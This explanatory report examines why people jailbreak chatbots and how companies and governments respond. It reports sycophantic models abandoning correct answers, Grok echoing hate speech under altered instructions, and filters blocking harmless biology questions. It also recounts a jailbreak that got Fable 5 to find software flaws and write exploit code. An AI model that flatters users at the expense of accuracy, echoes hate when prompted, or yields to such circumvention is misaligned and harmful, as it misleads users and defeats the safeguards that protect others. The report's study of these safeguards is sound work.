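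Models sometimes withhold correct answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a test in which models chose "Unknown" for questions with two possible answers. When the researchers removed that option, the models got about 66% of the same questions right, which would be expected if they knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest. Pushing a model past "I don't know" can therefore produce more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, and the user sees both worded with the same confidence.

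## What does circumvention do to public trust in chatbots?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people trust chatbots less after learning about jailbreaks. Related studies suggest that bad publicity lowers trust somewhat, and that people distrust a chatbot that contradicts them even when it is more accurate. Whether a loss of trust does any harm depends on whether the chatbot deserved that trust.

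### Trust and trustworthiness

How much people trust a chatbot can change independently of its trustworthiness, meaning how much trust it deserves. A company that quietly improves its filters makes its chatbot more trustworthy, but the public may not notice. A shocking screenshot can also lower trust in a chatbot that has not become any worse.

People can also trust a chatbot too much. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, point out that users who catch a chatbot's errors on subjects they know well may still trust it on subjects they cannot check. These users would benefit if bad news about chatbots made them more careful.

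Trust in a chatbot differs from trust in its maker. Someone may rely on ChatGPT to convert a recipe and still doubt that OpenAI will handle personal data responsibly. A jailbreak is evidence about the company's safeguards but only weak evidence about whether the chatbot will convert the recipe correctly.

In practice, people make only some of these distinctions. One interviewee in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) trusted AI for practical help at work but distrusted news written by AI. The same study found that people did not always clearly separate the different things they were trusting.

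### What surveys have found

In February 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults, 49% of whom used chatbots. Among all adults, 28% thought using chatbots helped keep them informed and only 5% thought it hurt. But 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. Four in ten expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one.

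These questions were about companies, government and AI in general, not whether people believed a chatbot's answers. In a YouGov survey that came closer to measuring this, 69% of Americans who used AI said they trusted it at least somewhat, as did 82% of avid users. That doesn't show that using AI builds trust, because people who distrust it have less reason to use it.

The share of Americans who lacked confidence in AI companies was also 59% in 2024, before chatbot use grew by about half and Grok's antisemitic posts made headlines. Any damage that publicised failures did to confidence in the industry as a whole was either too small to show in this figure or offset by something else. But lack of confidence rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. Politics explains that split more easily than jailbreaks do, since people in both parties could read about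 the same failures.

### How people perceive political slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Tests that give chatbots political quizzes, by contrast, measure slant without asking the people who read the answers.

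People perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did. People perceived OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least, with a slant four times as large in OpenAI's. The models from Elon Musk's xAI came second, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased answers.

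One answer that people perceived as left-leaning came from an Alibaba model. The answer was an argument for abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that human life is always valuable, with no mention of victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime.

The researchers then prompted models to take a neutral stance. On the death penalty, a Google model now acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments for both sides. People found such answers less biased and of higher quality, and trusted them more. They were also more willing to use the model that wrote them, although Republicans' interest rose only modestly. This kind of instruction is steering, so users can get a chatbot they trust more without circumventing its safeguards.

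The answer people trust more isn't necessarily more accurate. Hall warns that people may see a correct answer as slanted and a wrong one as neutral. The study mostly avoided that problem by asking about conflicts of values, which facts alone can't settle, so its results are a poor guide to how a chatbot should answer questions about vaccines.

### Trusting a chatbot that agrees

A user who gets a chatbot to share their political views may trust it more, even though it has become no more accurate. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants viewed chatbots that agreed with their political opinions as unbiased, and chatbots that challenged those opinions as highly biased. Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbots also made participants' opinions more extreme and increased their certainty, mainly because those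 chatbots gave only one side's facts.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured accuracy as well as trust. They used system prompts to make three versions of one OpenAI model: an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly agreeable one and a strongly agreeable one. They also tested the unmodified model. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the unmodified one 59.6% and the strongly agreeable one 8.7%.

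About 400 people then each used one of the four versions, either to discuss policies such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on an email. Although the objective version was more accurate than the unmodified one, they rated it less trustworthy. They also rated it less respectful and satisfying than any of the others. They did not rate the two agreeable versions significantly higher than the unmodified one, which already agreed with users most of the time.

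A chatbot may lose more trust by opposing people's views than it gains by agreeing with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants gave a balanced chatbot an average trust rating of 5.49, one that reinforced their views 5.17 and one that opposed them 4.56. With only about 14 people in the opposing group, the study is too small to establish that people trust a balanced chatbot more than one that agrees with them, but it fits the finding that people trusted neutral answers more. People may therefore trust a chatbot that shares their politics more than one from the other side, but no more than a balanced one.

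People seem to choose a chatbot mainly because it agrees with them. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, offered 293 Americans a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot for checking political headlines. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, and among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one. The right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate, recognising 80% to 86% of true headlines across the study's two experiments, compared with 88% to 91% for the other. The conservatives who chose it had no way of knowing this.

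In the other experiment, 412 people had to use both chatbots. The chatbot's politics made little difference to how much its verdict changed their trust in a headline. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as a correct verdict raised it.

Naming a well-known chatbot as the source of a fact-check can make people's reactions partisan. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reported in *@Grok Is This True?*, reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when people knew that Grok had written them, but reactions to Perplexity's did not.

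### Screenshots that hide the prompt

A screenshot of a chatbot's reply usually leaves out the system prompt, the custom instructions and the earlier messages. Assigning a persona can shift a model's political answers to almost any position, so a user can get an outrageous reply, crop out the instructions and post the result. Readers may think the chatbot normally answers this way and trust it less, although it did what the user had asked.

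Even ordinary-looking instructions can greatly change how biased a chatbot appears. The forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* describes an attempt to repeat a Washington Post test of political balance. With the newspaper's instructions, the results were similar. When the writer removed a 30-word limit on answers, the share that gave only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%. It fell to 34% when the writer removed all the instructions, which had also asked for simple language. A 30-word answer has little room for a second side. This was one person's informal check, and it was possible only because the Post had stated its method, which people who post screenshots seldom do.

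Nobody seems to have measured how many widely shared screenshots leave out the prompts behind them, or how much those screenshots reduce trust in chatbots. The same uncertainty can also make it easier for a company to blame a genuine failure on users' tricks. Musk gave that kind of explanation for Grok's posts in July 2025.

### What happened to Grok

Grok answers people publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), Grok repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. The next day Elon Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, as Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports.

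Some users did provoke Grok. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) traces some of the posts to a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had mocked children killed in a Texas flood. One user asked Grok which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. The question was leading, but it used no code, persona or false claim of purpose. Grok also made some of the Nazi references without any prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

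xAI's own investigation put the main cause inside the company. In the statement that Engadget quotes, xAI explained that an update on the night of 7 July had brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. They told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". As a result, Grok echoed hate speech already in the thread. A few days earlier, xAI had also added a public instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

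Musk later named both causes, blaming "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. The operator had weakened the safeguards, and some users took advantage. Czopek describes two earlier incidents that year in which users had even less to do with the failure:

| 2025 | What Grok did | What happened at xAI | What users did |
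|---|---|---|---|
| February | Avoided naming Musk as a spreader of misinformation | An employee changed the instructions | Asked Grok to show its reasoning, which exposed the change |
| May | Raised "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes | Someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the instructions | Asked ordinary questions |
| July | Praised Hitler | An update restored old instructions | Baited Grok in some cases |

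These incidents gave people good reason to trust xAI less, but much less reason to distrust chatbots from companies that use different instructions and different checks on who can change them.

British opinion of Grok is poor. In YouGov's *Have Grok's controversies left it trailing behind other AI brands*, the public's general impression of Grok scores −22.4 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with an average of −1.2 for AI brands. YouGov can't tell whether the cause is the controversies, Musk or both, and it gives no scores from before July 2025 for comparison.

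Grok also scores −19.6 for quality, which covers perceived accuracy, against an average of −3.6. Its measured accuracy looks better. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a study in which Grok 3, the version behind the July posts, agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 social media posts, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). The study covers only one kind of task, but it suggests that a chatbot can lose its reputation for accuracy over failures that have little to do with its ordinary answers.

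### When one failure makes the news

One chatbot's failure might also lower trust in other chatbots. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), about 720 people read a story about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with its work. People who read that version thought worse of the assistant's morals, and of human or chatbot assistants in general.

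In a second experiment with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and participants judged all humans and all AIs. The human's misconduct no longer affected opinions of other humans, but the AI's still affected opinions of other AIs. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans. They measured moral judgements, not trust, and their fictional chatbot did harm on purpose. The wide gap between Grok and other brands in Britain suggests that people distinguish between real chatbots to some extent.

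Other people's opinions can affect trust too. In a randomised experiment on a representative American sample, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that negative feedback from others lowered people's trust in AI search results and positive feedback raised it. A viral post about a jailbreak may also lower trust, although it concerns a chatbot's safeguards rather than the answer someone is reading.

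The most direct evidence comes from the 92 people whom Yu and colleagues asked to jailbreak ChatGPT. When invited to comment afterwards, 33 said they were astonished that a system that seemed so secure could be manipulated. Only eight said they trusted it less, while 53 thought stronger security and regulation were urgently needed.

Eight out of 92 is not a reliable estimate of how many people would lose trust in a chatbot after a jailbreak. Participants wrote whatever came to mind, so some may have lost trust without mentioning it. The researchers did not measure trust beforehand or compare participants with people who had not tried a jailbreak. Most people also only read about jailbreaks, which may affect them less than carrying one out.

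### Suspicion that someone has altered a chatbot

People who know that hidden instructions or retraining can change a chatbot's answers may start to doubt honest answers too. The closest test of this doubt is *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial, and ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it while staying truthful.

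Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. That version reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants completely gave up their original belief, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest version. Those who read it also wrote and argued more.

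When people were warned about biased training before a conversation with a chatbot, their general trust in AI chatbots fell only slightly, by a tenth of a standard deviation. Their doubt mostly affected that conversation. The warning was not about tampering by a user, but suspicion of tampering could plausibly have a similar effect.

Here the doubt made people less likely to accept the consensus of experts. If ChatGPT had been spreading propaganda, the same doubt would have protected them. But doubt doesn't always reduce a chatbot's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of an agreeable chatbot but not how much it swayed them. A survey that measures only trust could miss this influence.

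### The case for testing in public

Publicising jailbreaks may instead help people judge safeguards correctly, as one hobbyist in Inie and colleagues' study hoped. If the public wrongly believes a safeguard is reliable, a demonstration corrects the mistake, and the resulting loss of trust is a benefit.

Grok's history offers some support. In February 2025 users discovered the instruction that protected Musk by asking Grok to show its reasoning, and an xAI engineer said the company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts for outsiders to examine. During the July incident it credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it find faults quickly, according to CBS News. The company had an interest in presenting a scandal this way, but the February case shows that public probing can reveal something the operator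 had not disclosed.

The argument's weakness is that the public sees mainly the successful jailbreaks. Suppose 1,000 people each try a jailbreak once, and 2% succeed. The 20 who succeed post screenshots, and the other 980 post nothing. If the company then halves the success rate and another 1,000 people try, ten new screenshots still appear, and readers can't tell that the safeguards have improved. To judge the safeguards correctly, they would need to know how many attempts failed, what the users typed and which version of the chatbot they used. The AI Security Institute's timed tests come closer to providing this information.

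A successful jailbreak is a good reason to doubt a company's claim that its chatbot will not help with a certain crime, but a poor reason to doubt the chatbot's answer about a tax deadline, because the jailbreak affects only the conversation in which someone uses it. By contrast, the instructions that xAI restored in July 2025 could affect Grok's replies to anyone on X.

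## How do companies and governments respond, and does the response fit the motive?

Companies have put most of their visible effort into filtering the most dangerous subjects, which does little for users who want a love scene or a different political tone. They have also made some of these filters more precise, so they block fewer harmless questions. The US government has restricted two models after a reported jailbreak and set neutrality rules for the models it buys. Researchers have tested hardly any of these responses to see whether they reduce the number of people who try to get around safeguards.

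### Stronger filters and their cost

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first filters of this type cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but needed 23.7% more computing power and refused slightly more harmless queries. In the newer version, a check that uses little computing power examines the model's internal activity in every conversation and sends anything suspicious to a stronger filter, which examines the question and answer together. The first check can tolerate many false alarms because it doesn't refuse queries itself. Red teamers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

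Anthropic made the filters much broader for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly blocked almost all biology questions because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" set off the filter. In August Anthropic retrained the filter on more detailed rules, and in its tests it passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. In September it told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filters, according to Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell.

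The biology update mostly helps people who want to understand a lab result or study for an exam. Many questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises against using Fable for professional biology. Life scientists can apply for looser filters on some other Claude models, which helps people who can prove their profession but not novelists.

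When a request to Fable is blocked, the user usually gets the weaker model's answer and a notice about the switch. This is more open than the vague partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested, because the user knows that something has changed. If the weaker model also blocks the request, Anthropic suggests editing the message and trying again. A user who follows that advice would count as a jailbreaker under the British survey's broad definition.

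To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for some requests that its filters block before the model replies. The charge hardly matters for a single request but adds up over thousands of automated attempts. A biologist whose harmless question sets off the filter also pays it.

Fable 5 originally had hidden limits on help with developing advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic made them visible and apologised, but warned that users might see more false positives (Fortune, 2026). The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to make robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Hidden limits might reduce jailbreak attempts, because users see no refusal to get around. But those users also won't know to appeal or take the question elsewhere, and may mistake a restricted answer for the model's best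 work.

### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

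Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, including those from people who had never tried to jailbreak anything.

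The company and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort an attack then requires and how easily others could find the method. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. For example, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

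The scale does not include the user's motive, which a company can rarely determine anyway. It would help a company respond mildly to a hobbyist's trick that exposes nothing new, even if the hobbyist has broken the rules.

### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all forbid users from getting around safeguards. The table draws on the current policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers xAI's products under the company's new name. Google's general terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, add the exception for testers.

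| Company | What it forbids | Who may test | Other exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing" | People it has invited or accepted | Case by case, for approved partners |
| Anthropic | Intentionally bypassing guardrails | People with prior authorisation | Adjusted safeguards for some verified professionals |
| Google | Jailbreaking and circumventing safety filters | People in its safety and bug testing programmes | Possible on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds |
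| xAI (SpaceXSI) | Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and circumventing safeguards | Its official red team and people with written consent | None stated |

None of the four companies protects testers on the basis of good intentions alone. xAI's requirements have become more formal, since an older version of its *Acceptable Use Policy* required only the company's "official blessing". Google's artistic exception comes closest to covering a novelist, but Google decides when to grant it.

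Google notifies users after a confirmed violation, according to its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. If they repeatedly violate the policy, Google can restrict their use of its AI tools or of their whole Google account, and they can appeal. The risk of losing their email would deter many people much more than the risk of losing a chatbot. Google's *Abuse monitoring* explains that the company keeps developers' prompts and the model's replies for 55 days to look for violations.

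Bans probably deter casual users more than criminals, who can open new accounts or run a model privately, but no published study seems to have measured this. Bans also don't address the reason someone tried to get around a safeguard. For example, a writer banned after arguing with a mistaken refusal still needs to write the scene the chatbot refused to help with.

No US federal law appears to make jailbreaking a chatbot a crime in itself, though using the output for fraud or hacking can be a crime. Breaking a company's usage policy also breaks its terms of service, so the company can close the user's account or take legal action.

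### Rewards and protection for testers

OpenAI launched a public bounty programme for safety problems in March 2026, but it excludes ordinary jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI rewards more dangerous discoveries through a private programme, whose members apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In July it doubled that programme's reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's equivalent pays up to $35,000 on similar terms and accepts only people with relevant experience, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Anthropic also takes reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that connects companies with security researchers.

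These programmes suit the participants in Inie and colleagues' study who wanted paid work. They are a much poorer fit for those who wanted an audience, because a confidentiality agreement limits what a tester can publish. The participant who hoped to show the public how weak the safeguards were would have had to choose between that goal and the payment. People who do it for fun may find that the programmes don't cover the jokes they like best.

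Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 stop professional testers from using it for bug-bounty work or authorised attacks on a client's systems, because criminals would ask for the same help. The company plans to keep blocking such requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

People who test chatbots without the company's permission have little legal protection. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety researchers from a federal ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

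### Adult modes and age checks

Allowing sexual role-play would be the simplest way to stop adults from jailbreaking chatbots for it. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to create erotica with ChatGPT from that December, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*. OpenAI delayed the feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). When explaining a delay, the company had said only that other work mattered to more users and that it still believed in "treating adults like adults", as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reports. The feature still had no launch date in September 2026,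 according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

Anthropic's policy bans all erotic chats. xAI's policy prohibits pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, but has no general ban on sexual content. An adult who wants erotic chats therefore has more reason to change services than to argue with Claude.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed ChatGPT users in a stricter mode for minors if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. The estimate uses signals such as the topics a person discusses, when they use ChatGPT and how old the account is, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026). An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can prove their age by sending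 a live selfie or an identity document to an outside company. Some adults will not want to do this, which gives them a new reason to look for a way around the safeguards.

An age-based safeguard has the clear advantage of not depending on the user's stated purpose. Adam Raine's family say he got past some of ChatGPT's protections by giving a false reason, and a false reason should not move a teenager into the adult version. But the protections still have to work once switched on. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes tests by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media in which some of the promised protections failed.

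### Viewpoint settings and political neutrality

Users who want partisan answers seldom need a jailbreak if they can set the chatbot's viewpoint, but that setting is no use to someone who wants help with theft. A company could also try to make the default viewpoint more balanced, which would suit users who suspect a slant and don't want to choose a viewpoint themselves.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no default can be fully neutral and that even silence favours whichever side is already stronger. It recommends partial substitutes, each with drawbacks, which the researchers rated by judgement rather than measurement. Giving everyone the same answer treats users equally but leaves them less control. Matching each user's politics gives them more control but is rated worse for fairness and safety. Presenting every reasonable view is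 rated fairer, but the answers get long and somebody has to decide which views are reasonable.

In July 2025 US President Donald Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms and fails to correct the problem may have to pay for removing its system. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the requirements into their contracts, and to obtain from suppliers documents on how their models work and a way for staff to report bad answers.

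The order does not directly regulate public chatbots, although a company may prefer to build one model for both markets. In tests published the year after the order, Törnberg and Schimmel still found that all six models they tested leaned left. The order also exempts judgements that the user requests, so it does not restrict steering and gives partisans no new reason to try a jailbreak.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that people trusted neutral answers more, but did not test whether those people would then stop trying to change the chatbot's politics.

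### Hosting sites and forums

Hosting sites and forums can remove what people publish, but they do so late, and copies of a deleted model often stay available elsewhere. In late 2025, Reddit banned ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 200,000 followers, after members traded ways to make chatbots undress women in photographs. Closing a forum makes it harder to find prompts to copy, which should affect casual users most. It also scatters the hobbyists who shared their findings there.

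Some developers use licences instead. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* forbids users from overriding safety filters, even in modified versions of Google's open medical models. A hospital supplier has good reason to obey such a licence, but Google cannot see what someone does on a private computer.

Developers have also tried to make models harder to alter. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, which researchers have reversed by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples. Leaving the dangerous material out of the original training data seems to last longer. This would hinder people trying to develop weapons more than trolls trying to write offensive text, because it works better against complex tasks than simple ones.

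### Matching the response to the user

| Response | Users it could influence | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger filters | People seeking dangerous help from a leading chatbot | Resistance to expert attacks, but not crimes prevented |
| More precise filters | People with harmless requests | Fewer blocked requests, but not whether fewer people then try jailbreaks |
| Account bans | People with an account they value | No published test of deterrence |
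| Adult mode | Adults who want sexual content | Nothing yet, because OpenAI has not launched it |
| Viewpoint settings and neutral defaults | Partisans and people who suspect a slant | Changes in answers and trust, but not in circumvention |
| Bounties | Professionals and people who want to become one | Flaws found, but not whether hobbyists publish less |

The table has no obvious row for fun and curiosity, which about half of the British jailbreakers gave as reasons. Better filters may even make jailbreaking more interesting for the most committed users. A company could offer an open challenge with harmless targets, where anyone may try to break the safeguards and publish the result. That would suit these users better than a confidential programme for experts, but we can only guess whether it would draw them away from the ordinary product.

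### Is circumvention legitimate?

The case for the user rests on adult autonomy and access to information. It is strongest when nobody else is at risk and the provider's rules allow the request. A nurse who rewords a question about a drug dose after a mistaken refusal gets only what the company meant to offer. Fisher and colleagues add that a refusal can do harm, for instance by keeping members of a minority from learning their rights.

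One objection is that the company cannot tell the nurse from someone planning a poisoning, and a method that works for her also works for the poisoner. Rewording a question in private doesn't spread the method, but a person who publishes a reliable jailbreak can't choose who will use it. Jailbreaks can also affect other users. In the Fable 5 episode, the fix for one jailbreak led to more mistaken blocks for other people.

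Providers also claim a right to set terms for their own service. Fisher and colleagues note that private companies have free-speech rights, and a customer who dislikes one chatbot can usually choose another. This argument is a good answer to an adult who wants erotica from Claude, but it is weaker when every major company forbids the same thing. It is weaker still when a company hides a limit, because customers cannot agree to a restriction they don't know about.

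The provider's claim also weakens once it has given away a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1. Someone who alters such a model to write malware may not break a promise to its developer, but can still wrong the people whose computers the malware attacks.

Much of the dispute is therefore about who should bear the consequences of a mistaken refusal. Anthropic's rule against intentionally bypassing safeguards appears to apply even when the block is a mistake. The rule is easier to defend if a blocked user can report the mistake and soon get an answer, because a nurse who needs to know a drug dose during her shift can't wait for the company to retrain its filter.
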